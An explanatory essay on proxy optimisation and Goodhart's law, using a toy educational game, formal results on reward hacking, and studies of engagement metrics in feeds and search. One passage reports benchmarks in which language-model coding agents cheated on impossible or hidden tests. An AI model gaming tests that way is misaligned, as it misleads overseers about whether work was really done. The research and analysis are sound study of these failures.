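Suppose a studio has ten units of design effort to spend on an educational game. It spends e units on making the game easy and pleasant and t units on making it teach, so e + t = 10. The two matter equally, and both have diminishing returns, so the first unit of work does more good than the tenth. We can model this with square roots, making the true value of the game √e + √t. The studio can only measure the effect of ease, perhaps through play time, so its tuner maximises the proxy √e.

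| Effort on ease | Effort on teaching | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The game starts with two units on ease. Until ease has five units, the tuner does what the studio wants, because each unit it moves from teaching to ease adds more value than it removes. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. With eight units on ease, the true value is back where it started, and with ten it is well below that. Moving the last unit does the most harm, raising the proxy by only 0.16 while lowering the value from teaching by a full point.

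The studio could have had excellent evidence for its proxy. If its designers had built three versions by hand, with one, two and three units on ease, the correlation between proxy and true value would have been above 0.99 for those versions, compared with about 0.19 across all possible splits. The designers' data would have been accurate but limited to the part of the design space where the proxy tracks true value.

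The proxy rewards ease, which is worth having. The tuner pushes ease to the extreme because shifting effort from teaching to ease always raises the score. It would stop in the middle only if the score included something that gets worse as ease increases. Teaching is the only thing that does, and the studio left it out of the score.

### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. They describe the state of the world by a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and they assume the following:

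- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser can move through any feasible states, and eventually gets the proxy as high as it can go.

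Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. For example, if a social feed's proxy omits diversity, a design with more diversity than the minimum can't be final. Lowering diversity slightly would free some resources, and spending them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score. This holds however small the gain is. Diversity falls because it uses resources that could raise the score, even if the proxy doesn't penalise it.

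This theorem alone doesn't establish any harm, because an attribute at its minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem does. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact. Here this means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, an optimiser can maximise some incomplete proxy without utility staying below u.

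Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The condition holds if utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost never gets close to zero, and every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. In the ten-unit game, each further unit of effort that the tuner moves from teaching to ease adds less utility through ease and removes more through teaching. The sensitivity of ease is 1/(2√e), which falls from 0.35 at two units to 0.16 at ten. The sensitivity of teaching starts at 0.18 and grows without limit as the effort on it approaches zero.

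Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose the feed starts with 7 each for diversity and well-being and 1 each for the other two, a total of 16. The best possible feed has 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can fall to zero, maximising the proxy leaves the feed with about 7.07 of each proxy attribute and a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, ending in a net loss whichever pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

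Designers tend to leave out attributes that are hard to measure. Revenue is easy to measure, diversity takes some work, and community well-being is extremely hard. So a tuner will tend to degrade the attributes that nobody is measuring, and the lack of measurement also makes the damage hard to see.

### Where real products differ

A real tuner has much less freedom than the optimiser in the theorem. It can only change the parameters on its list, within ranges set by an engineer. In the number-line experiments, for example, no setting could remove the number line. These limits protect against extreme designs, but the protection weakens as the design space grows, and an agent that writes its own code has a very large design space.

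Users also react to attributes that the proxy leaves out. In the model, reducing an omitted attribute has no effect on the proxy. But people playing Flappy Bird lost interest when the hidden help did nearly everything, which kept the tuner away from that design. If people leave a product once it stops being any good, play time reflects some of the quality that nobody measured. This is probably the best thing about engagement as a proxy, but it only works for faults that users notice quickly and are free to act on, such as boredom. It doesn't work when a child gets a gold star for a poor estimate, because the child has no sign that anything is wrong.

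The theorem also describes where the process ends up, but not how long it takes. A tuner that runs for a day and a half might stop while the proxy and the true value are both still rising, or well after they have stopped rising together. The proxy would look good in either case.

Finally, loss can be unlimited only if some attribute can get worse without limit. At worst, a one-minute maths game can waste a minute or teach a child something false. The ten-unit game loses only about a quarter of its starting value because effort on teaching can't go below zero. For most products, the theorem is better evidence of which way a design will drift than of how far.

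### Picking the luckiest design

Winning designs can disappoint even when the proxy is good, because the design with the highest score probably benefited from lucky measurement error. Suppose a tuner tests 100 equally good designs, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the design with the highest score will appear about 2.5 units better than it is. This overestimate grows with the number of designs tested, from about 1.5 units with ten designs to about 3.2 with a thousand.

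This does not harm users, because the winner is as good as any of the other designs. It does produce a false report of progress, which a second test on new users would correct. If the designs also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation as the errors, then the best of 100 will have a measured score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. Half of the apparent gain disappears on retesting, but the rest is real, so hard selection on a noisy score was still worth doing.

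That reassuring result depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus a random discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, optimising the measure too hard has only a weak effect. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal has, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest scores, because large discrepancies are common enough to determine which scores are highest. Engagement data may have a similar problem, because a few people who leave a game running overnight can raise the average for a mediocre design.

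The ten-unit game has no noise at all, and the tuner still makes it worse.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

People often describe both problems as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four effects, which often occur together.

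In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever else affects it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. The lucky designs above are another case, though the height example is slightly different because measuring the players again would not help. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to counter, since a Bayesian estimate can discount extreme scores by the right amount.

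In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the design into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as happens after the fifth unit in the ten-unit game. This is harder to anticipate because data on ordinary designs contains no sign of the change.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) explain in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* that changing one may then not affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of chatbot answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers of the same quality.

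With engagement, it is especially easy to mistake a correlation for a cause. Children who like maths may both play a maths game longer and learn more. If a tuner adds a countdown that starts the next round automatically, all the children may play longer, but they won't like maths any more than before. Because an A/B test assigns children at random, it can show that the countdown caused the extra play, but it can't show that extra play causes learning.

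*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. When a feed ranks posts by predicted comments, people who want attention can write posts that start arguments. Gao and colleagues did not expect this effect in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but they warned that later systems might be able to. The language-model agents that companies now use to run experiments on feeds may not have the same weakness.

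### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers have tried to define reward hacking precisely enough to prove things about it. The two best-known definitions differ on how bad a proxy has to be to qualify.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation. For a tuner, a choice of design can play the same part. They define a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

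J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's expected total under the proxy and J₂ is its expected total under the true reward. In other words, it must be possible to switch policies in a way that raises one and lowers the other. A single such pair is enough, whether or not any search would ever find it. The ten-unit game is hackable because of the pair at five and ten units. If the studio limited the tuner to whole numbers of units up to five, it would be unhackable.

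Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is together worth no more than any single thing included.

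But the two-room proxy is only safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, it could clean the attic a tenth of the time and otherwise do nothing. Compared with always cleaning the kitchen, this policy has a higher proxy score (0.1 against 0) but a lower true value (0.1 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same score. The same is true if the agent may only use policies that are close to the best on the proxy. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor identical to the true reward in its ranking.

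Bandit algorithms use random policies of this kind when they split traffic. Suppose versions A, B and C of a game keep 60%, 75% and 90% of players for another round, and produce learning gains of 1, 5 and 6 points. Sending 40% of players to A and 60% to C keeps 78% of them, with an average gain of 4 points, while sending everyone to B keeps 75%, with an average gain of 5. The proxy and the true objective are therefore hackable, even though they rank the three versions identically.

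Skalse and colleagues concede that this standard is "arguably too strict". It counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, which a search for high proxy scores is unlikely to find. They also note that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies, and optimising them led to hacking in only five of nine settings.

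Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies in practice. Designers have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and pick a measure that tracks the goal within it. So the definition has two parts. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy does worse in truth than the base policy:

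J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving the two go together. The optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which lets traffic on the motorway flow freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their simulations. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restriction left the true reward far below its starting level. In one simulation, the penalty for journey time became about 25 times as large. In another, which simulated insulin doses, the proxy prioritised cutting the cost of insulin, and the penalty for poor health became about eight times as large. In a toy garden, a robot learned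 to stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. These results show that the definition fits recognised cases of reward hacking, but they don't show how common reward hacking is, because most of the simulations came from earlier research on it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues, and the ten-unit game shows by how much. Suppose the base policy picks one, two or three units of ease with equal probability, for an average true value of 4.21. A tuner that stops at seven units has passed the best design and made the game worse than it was at five, which is enough to make the proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But the true value at seven is 4.38, still above the base policy's average, so no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and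 colleagues' definition. Under that definition, hacking begins only a little after the eighth unit.

The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues is much easier for a product team to use. The team only needs to measure the true objective under the old and new designs, which takes a single experiment, whereas the other definition needs the true ranking of every design the tuner could reach. However, it misses a case that matters for products, where a tuner doubles play time but learning stays exactly the same. Learning has not fallen below the base, but the children have spent twice as long for no extra benefit.

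Requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward also gives little protection. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that this requirement lets the two differ by any amount in situations the base policy never visits, which a strong optimiser may exploit. A company can show that time spent correlates with satisfaction among its current users and designs, and that result can stay true while a tuner moves to new designs where the correlation fails.

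### An environment evolved for engagement

In those simulations, the optimiser controls an agent's behaviour. A product tuner instead changes people's surroundings and leaves them to respond. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates this arrangement.

A simulated person moves around a grid, trying to meet five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's order: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Some squares satisfy a need. Each of these has a *salience* (how attractive it is to the person) and a *replenishment rate* (how quickly it satisfies the need). The person goes to the most salient square they have found for their most basic unmet need and stays until they have met it or a more basic need becomes pressing again. *Flourishing* is the average number of needs met, and *engagement* is time spent meeting needs.

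Lehman first compared two fixed environments. In the supportive one, the squares that attracted the person most also worked best. The other had extra belonging squares that were very attractive but worked poorly, to represent a feed you scroll when lonely. Engagement was higher there and flourishing lower. The person stayed on the weak squares for so long that hunger or safety had become urgent again by the time belonging was satisfied, so the person rarely got as far as esteem.

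Lehman then let an evolutionary algorithm design the environment. It started from the supportive version and could change the salience, replenishment rate and number of belonging squares. When it maximised flourishing, engagement rose too, because the person spent less time wandering. When it maximised engagement, flourishing also rose at first. Later designs raised engagement further by using many attractive squares that hardly worked, and flourishing fell. Flourishing rose and fell in the same way in the ten-unit game, but here a search algorithm produced the bad design on its own.

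Lehman calls the results "intuitive, given the assumptions", which is fair. The simulated person always trusts salience, never learns that a square is disappointing, and can't leave. Real users can, to some extent, distrust salience, learn what disappoints them, and leave, and a model that included this would probably find a less extreme design. The simulation still shows that a search can begin with a good product, improve it for a while and then ruin it, with no change in its instructions. Someone who checked early and found both measures rising would have wrongly concluded that the product would keep improving.

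### Searches over genetic circuits

Researchers can rarely check how good every design in a space really is. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) comes close by using a technical problem with no users. Biologists can build logic circuits out of genes and put them into living cells. They can choose the genetic parts in many ways, and a fast simulator can rank the resulting designs by how clearly the circuit's "on" output differs from its "off" output. Slower or more specialised simulators estimate other properties, such as how much the circuit slows its host's growth.

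*Fidelity regret* is what you lose by trusting the cheap simulator:

regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the design with the best cheap score

Flynn scales regret so that 0 means the design chosen with the low-compute simulator was the best and 1 means it was the worst. He calculated it across 21,362 designs in 72 test cases. The average was 0.37. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 cases and exactly 0 in six.

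The results depended heavily on what the proxy simulator left out. For one set of yeast parts, average regret was 0.11 for signal quality and 0.80 for the burden on growth. The simulator has no term for burden, and the parts chosen using it happened to burden the cell heavily. Across all the sets of parts, the typical design chosen this way was better than about 93% of designs on signal quality but only about 55% on burden, where picking at random would give 50%. So the search often gives no help with a property missing from the proxy, rather than pushing it to its worst value as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem.

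Flynn then used two standard search algorithms to maximise the proxy score in 16 set-ups. The designs they returned had between 0.8 and 3.3 times the regret of the design the proxy simulator ranked highest. When language models proposed designs and could revise them after seeing the proxy score, average regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. Picking the best of many independent proposals did not raise regret, but it was already close to 0.9, which left little room for an increase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the proxy simulator's exact optimum in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, and its circuits had slightly more regret.

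In the most useful experiment, a control, Flynn judged one set of proposals, selected by the proxy score, against two references. As the search went on, regret for growth burden rose from 0.56 to 0.67. Regret fell from 0.31 to 0.20 for a measure of signal separation on which the proxy simulator's top-ranked design was also the best design. The designs and the amount of optimisation were identical, so the harm must have come from the difference between the proxy score and the reference.

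The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the references are also simulators, built from laboratory measurements of individual parts, and nobody tested the complete circuits. The main calculation also fixed the order of the parts. When Flynn allowed every order, regret in the worst case fell from 0.999 to 0.12, but regret stayed above zero in all eight cases he checked this way.

### When maximising a proxy does no harm

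Flynn's control shows the simplest safe case, where the design with the highest proxy score is also actually the best. A search that runs to the end will find that design, even if the proxy ranks others below it in the wrong order. This condition is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues set, but it requires the search to finish, because a tuner that stops early could stop on a design the proxy has misranked.

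A proxy can also safely leave out anything the tuner can't affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Facebook's tuning of its web servers was close to this case, since settings that reduce processor use have little effect on what people read.

A tuner that can affect the omitted attributes may still help for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivities leads to real improvement near the starting point, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources. This is why moving the first three units helps in the ten-unit game. The improvement lasts until the sensitivities are equal, at five units each, when someone has to stop the tuner or change the proxy.

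Even the extreme design can be an improvement when the omitted attribute matters little. If teaching were worth only 0.3√t, the game's value would rise from 2.26 at the start to 3.16 with all ten units on ease. The best design, with about nine units on ease, would be worth 3.30, so the tuner would overshoot but still make the game much better. Maximising play time may have this effect on a game that exists purely to entertain.

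Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about training language models on human feedback. This training improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but it can amplify any error in the learned reward. The ten-unit game doesn't show why stability matters, because the value of teaching in it never changes. A studio might choose its proxy when people play its game only to pass the time, and keep the same tuner running after schools start using the game for lessons, when teaching matters more.

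## In what ways can an engagement objective be wrong?

The proxy in the ten-unit game was wrong because it left out teaching. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly, or measure the right thing in too few places. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these faults into three kinds, a scheme Liu and colleagues still cite in 2026. Engagement metrics can have all three, as well as some faults of their own.

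### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*Misweighting* means that the proxy and the true objective include the same things but give them different weights. Anyone who scores feed designs by likes and comments has to decide how many likes a comment is worth. Suppose one design gets 100 likes and 10 comments per thousand visits, and another gets 70 likes and 20 comments. The first design scores higher only if a comment is worth less than three likes. More data on likes and comments won't show which weight is right, because that depends on what a comment does for the people involved.

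A modest error in the weights often does little damage. If the proxy in the ten-unit game gave teaching 80% of its proper weight, the tuner would stop at about six units on ease, for a true value of 4.44, compared with the best possible value of 4.47. At half the proper weight, it would stop at eight units, and the true value would be back at its starting level of 4.24. The value would drop to 3.16 only if teaching had no weight at all.

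*Ontological* misspecification means that the proxy measures a different concept from the one that matters. Pan and colleagues give the example of traffic congestion, which a city could measure by average speed or by average journey time. Using play time as a proxy for learning is another example. Changing the weights can't fix this proxy, because no part of the score measures learning.

A proxy with the wrong *scope* measures the right thing over too small an area, period or group. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Similarly, a tuner that measured watch time in only one tab could raise it by drawing viewers away from another tab, with no overall gain. YouTube's agents had a metric for the whole of YouTube as well as one for their own part of the service, and the wider metric guards against this problem.

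The three kinds of error overlap a little, since leaving something out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues classify one such omission, the political cost of lockdowns, as an ontological error.

### Do stronger optimisers make it worse?

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true objective. They strengthened the optimiser mainly by making the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times as large.

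Larger networks typically scored higher on the proxy, but the true score fell for five of the nine proxies. It fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with wrong scope. This fits the arithmetic of the ten-unit game, though nine cases are far too few to rank the three kinds of error. The count also depends on whether "stronger" means a larger network or longer training. For one proxy with wrong weights, in Riverraid, the true score did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall when an agent trained for longer, after a period in which both scores had risen.

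In four of the five bad cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. When small networks controlled a car at a motorway junction, the car merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, a behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues later found in the same simulator. Plotting the true score for the small networks would have given no warning of this change. The correlation between proxy and true score would not have helped much either, because it was usually still strongly positive after training.

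In the insulin case, two teams used the same simulator but disagreed about the true objective, so one team would have counted as an improvement what the other counted as reward hacking. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient with little money, so they took health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective. Larger networks kept the patient safer but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, even after allowing for the emergency visits avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues took health as the true objective and used a proxy that favoured cheap insulin.

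These results are now history, from small networks trained inside simulators, and later tests on language models don't support a simple rule that stronger systems hack more:

- *Coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly.* In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer tested, cheated 54% of the time on one set. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.
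- *Large programming projects.* Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, though never zero.
- *Models that handle images and text.* *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models and under better rewards, but the best combination still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.
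- *Thresholds.* *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much like the earlier phase transitions.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating understanding the specification and searching for longer as one ability. A better language model understands the specification better, so it can aim at what the user wants as well as at the tests. But in *SpecBench*, extra search steps did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. (The gap is an imperfect measure, since a weak model can fail the hidden tests through incompetence.) A bandit algorithm that chooses target sizes has no specification to understand, so more parameters and more users add only search. For such tuners, the older results are probably the better guide. The agents at YouTube and Kuaishou read instructions,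 so they may be more like the coding agents.

### When a worse product scores higher

Play time in the number-line game at least measured something children might like. Some engagement metrics measure the trouble that a product causes.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

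People made more queries because those who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements had not got any worse and so looked more relevant next to the bad results. Bing's executives had two top long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the experiment made the bug look like a success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if short experiments were a good guide to those goals, Bing would "intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue".

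No tuner was involved, and the analysts knew that the results were bad. But a tuner that controlled the ranking and aimed to increase queries or revenue per user would have been rewarded for keeping the bug.

To find out what had gone wrong with the metric, Kohavi and colleagues split it into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test of a search engine can't measure growth in the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version. Sessions per user should go up if people are satisfied, since they come back. Queries per session should usually go down, because a good search engine answers the question quickly. The total number of queries therefore combines a measure that should rise with quality and one that should usually fall.

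For example, someone who has ten sessions a month with two queries in each makes 20 queries. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person then has only nine sessions the next month, the total falls to 19.8, below the original 20.

Telling the tuner to minimise queries per session wouldn't be safe either, because people stop searching when they give up as well as when they find what they need. Kohavi and colleagues want fewer queries only if the user has completed the task, and task completion is hard to observe. Any count of effort, such as pages viewed on a help site or minutes spent in a navigation app, has the same ambiguity.

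### A horizon too short to see users leave

Kohavi and colleagues compare the Bing result to what happens when a shop raises its prices. Revenue rises at once but customers leave later, so a week-long test records the extra revenue and misses most of the loss of customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more insistent design raises each user's monthly use of an app by 5% but also raises the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 3%. In a two-week test, only about half a percentage point more users will have left, and the 5% gain easily outweighs that loss. After five months, total monthly use is slightly lower with the new design than with the old one. Over the whole time a user stays, the old design gets an average of 50 months of normal use (1/0.02), and the new one gets the equivalent of 35 (1.05/0.03), which is 30% less.

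*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of time horizon as a design risk separate from the choice of reward. Reinforcement-learning systems usually discount later rewards, so each step into the future counts a little less than the one before. A tuner that relies on week-long tests discounts much more harshly, counting the first seven days fully and ignoring everything afterwards.

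A short horizon can also make a good change look bad. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, citing a book by John Doerr, reports that engagement fell when YouTube penalised clickbait, then recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. The account has no comparison group, so the recovery might have had other causes. If the account is right, though, a tuner that evaluated the penalty by its first few weeks would have removed it.

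### Impulses and considered wishes

Measuring engagement for longer doesn't help if people keep coming back to something they wish they used less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

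Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", and treats the wishes of system 2 as what the user really wants. The user looks at a stream of items, such as videos, which four numbers describe:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call it *span*.
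- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. They call it *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding up the two phases gives:

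session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit in the first place, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results for different levels of moreishness are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
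| 0.91 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

The main result is that if a platform can change only moreishness, the design with the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. In this example, that happens at p = 10/11, with sessions of 15 items. Every experiment up to that point would have shown engagement rising, but just above that value the user goes "cold turkey" and never visits.

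Kleinberg and colleagues also consider the case where moreish content is more valuable to system 2. If the extra value is large enough, some moreishness is good for the user, and utility rises with engagement up to a point. But the design with the most engagement still leaves the user with no utility.

Session length alone can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the table, raising p to 0.8 lengthens sessions from five items to nine and cuts utility from 10 to 6. Better content with no moreishness and a span of 8/9 would also produce nine-item sessions, but with a utility of 18.

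Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging design and the most useful design differ in both engagement and utility, the more engaging one must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Maximising engagement is therefore nearly harmless if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, the value of an item stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best design has sessions of five items, their formula limits the user's loss to about 1.3, out of a utility of around 10.

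The model is theoretical, and its exact zero depends on the platform being able to make content as moreish as it likes. It also assumes that users correctly forecast how long they will stay and avoid any site that would harm them on balance. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep visiting a site that does them net harm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalises the model but still has system 2 decide whether to engage and system 1 decide for how long.

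### Changing the users

So far, this section has treated users as fixed. An algorithm that predicts what people will click can get better at predicting, or it can make people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own output changes the data it later receives. This can happen because people's tastes change or because some people leave, which changes the mix of users.

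Average engagement can rise because the mix of users changes, even if nothing improves for anyone. Suppose half of a game's 100 players play for 20 minutes a day and the other half play for 4 minutes, so the average is 12. If an update drives away all the light players, the average for active players rises to 20, although total play falls by a sixth. An A/B test would show the fall if it divided total play by everyone originally assigned to the update, but would show a large gain if it divided by active players only.

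An incentive to change users can exist without affecting an algorithm. A recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict, so the incentive is *hidden* from it. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens when a second algorithm tunes the first.

Krueger and colleagues began with a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and the simple learners mostly didn't. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners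 often cooperated. The reward hadn't changed, but the outer loop selected the learners that were doing well at the time, and those tended to be the ones benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

The same thing happened on a simulated news site. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and their interest in the top article affected how likely they were to return. With the outer loop, the recommender's accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Typically only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The outer loop reduced drift among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy and increased it only among the more accurate ones. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the tiny tests but failed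 here.

The simulation shows that adding a tuner can increase whatever drift is possible, with no change to the metric. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift in, so the simulation doesn't show that real feeds change people's tastes. The result is relevant to LinkedIn and YouTube, which also put a tuner on top of a recommender. But population-based training has more control than Bayesian optimisation, because it copies what the learners have learned as well as their settings. A tuner that adjusts a few ranking weights would probably have a weaker effect.

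### Does continued use show that people benefit?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. Lehman describes and rejects a revealed-preference defence of engagement as an objective, which is that if people freely choose to use something for longer, it must benefit them.

There are good reasons to treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Someone who spends an hour on a game gives up other uses of that hour, but gives up nothing by saying in a survey that they would like to read more about foreign policy. A company that ignored what people do in favour of its own idea of what is good for them would be paternalistic, and often wrong. The Flappy Bird players seem to have enjoyed the design that kept them playing.

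What people say they want is also an incomplete guide. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of a news service with their clicks. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists of interests between users. But on average, only about 23% of the categories in a user's stated interests or clicks appeared in both. A service that relied only on stated interests would miss much of what its users read.

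Staying with a product shows only that it seemed better than the alternatives at that moment. The alternative to a maths game may be a worksheet, and Bing's users still needed an answer. Both choices are free and sensible, but they are weak evidence of whether the design is good.

A person may also make a choice that they would not endorse. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looked for this conflict in young adults by showing them a mock feed of eight posts and asking them to divide coins among the types of content they wanted to see more of. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type one coin or none. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. This suggests that not all of their earlier use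 was doing them good.

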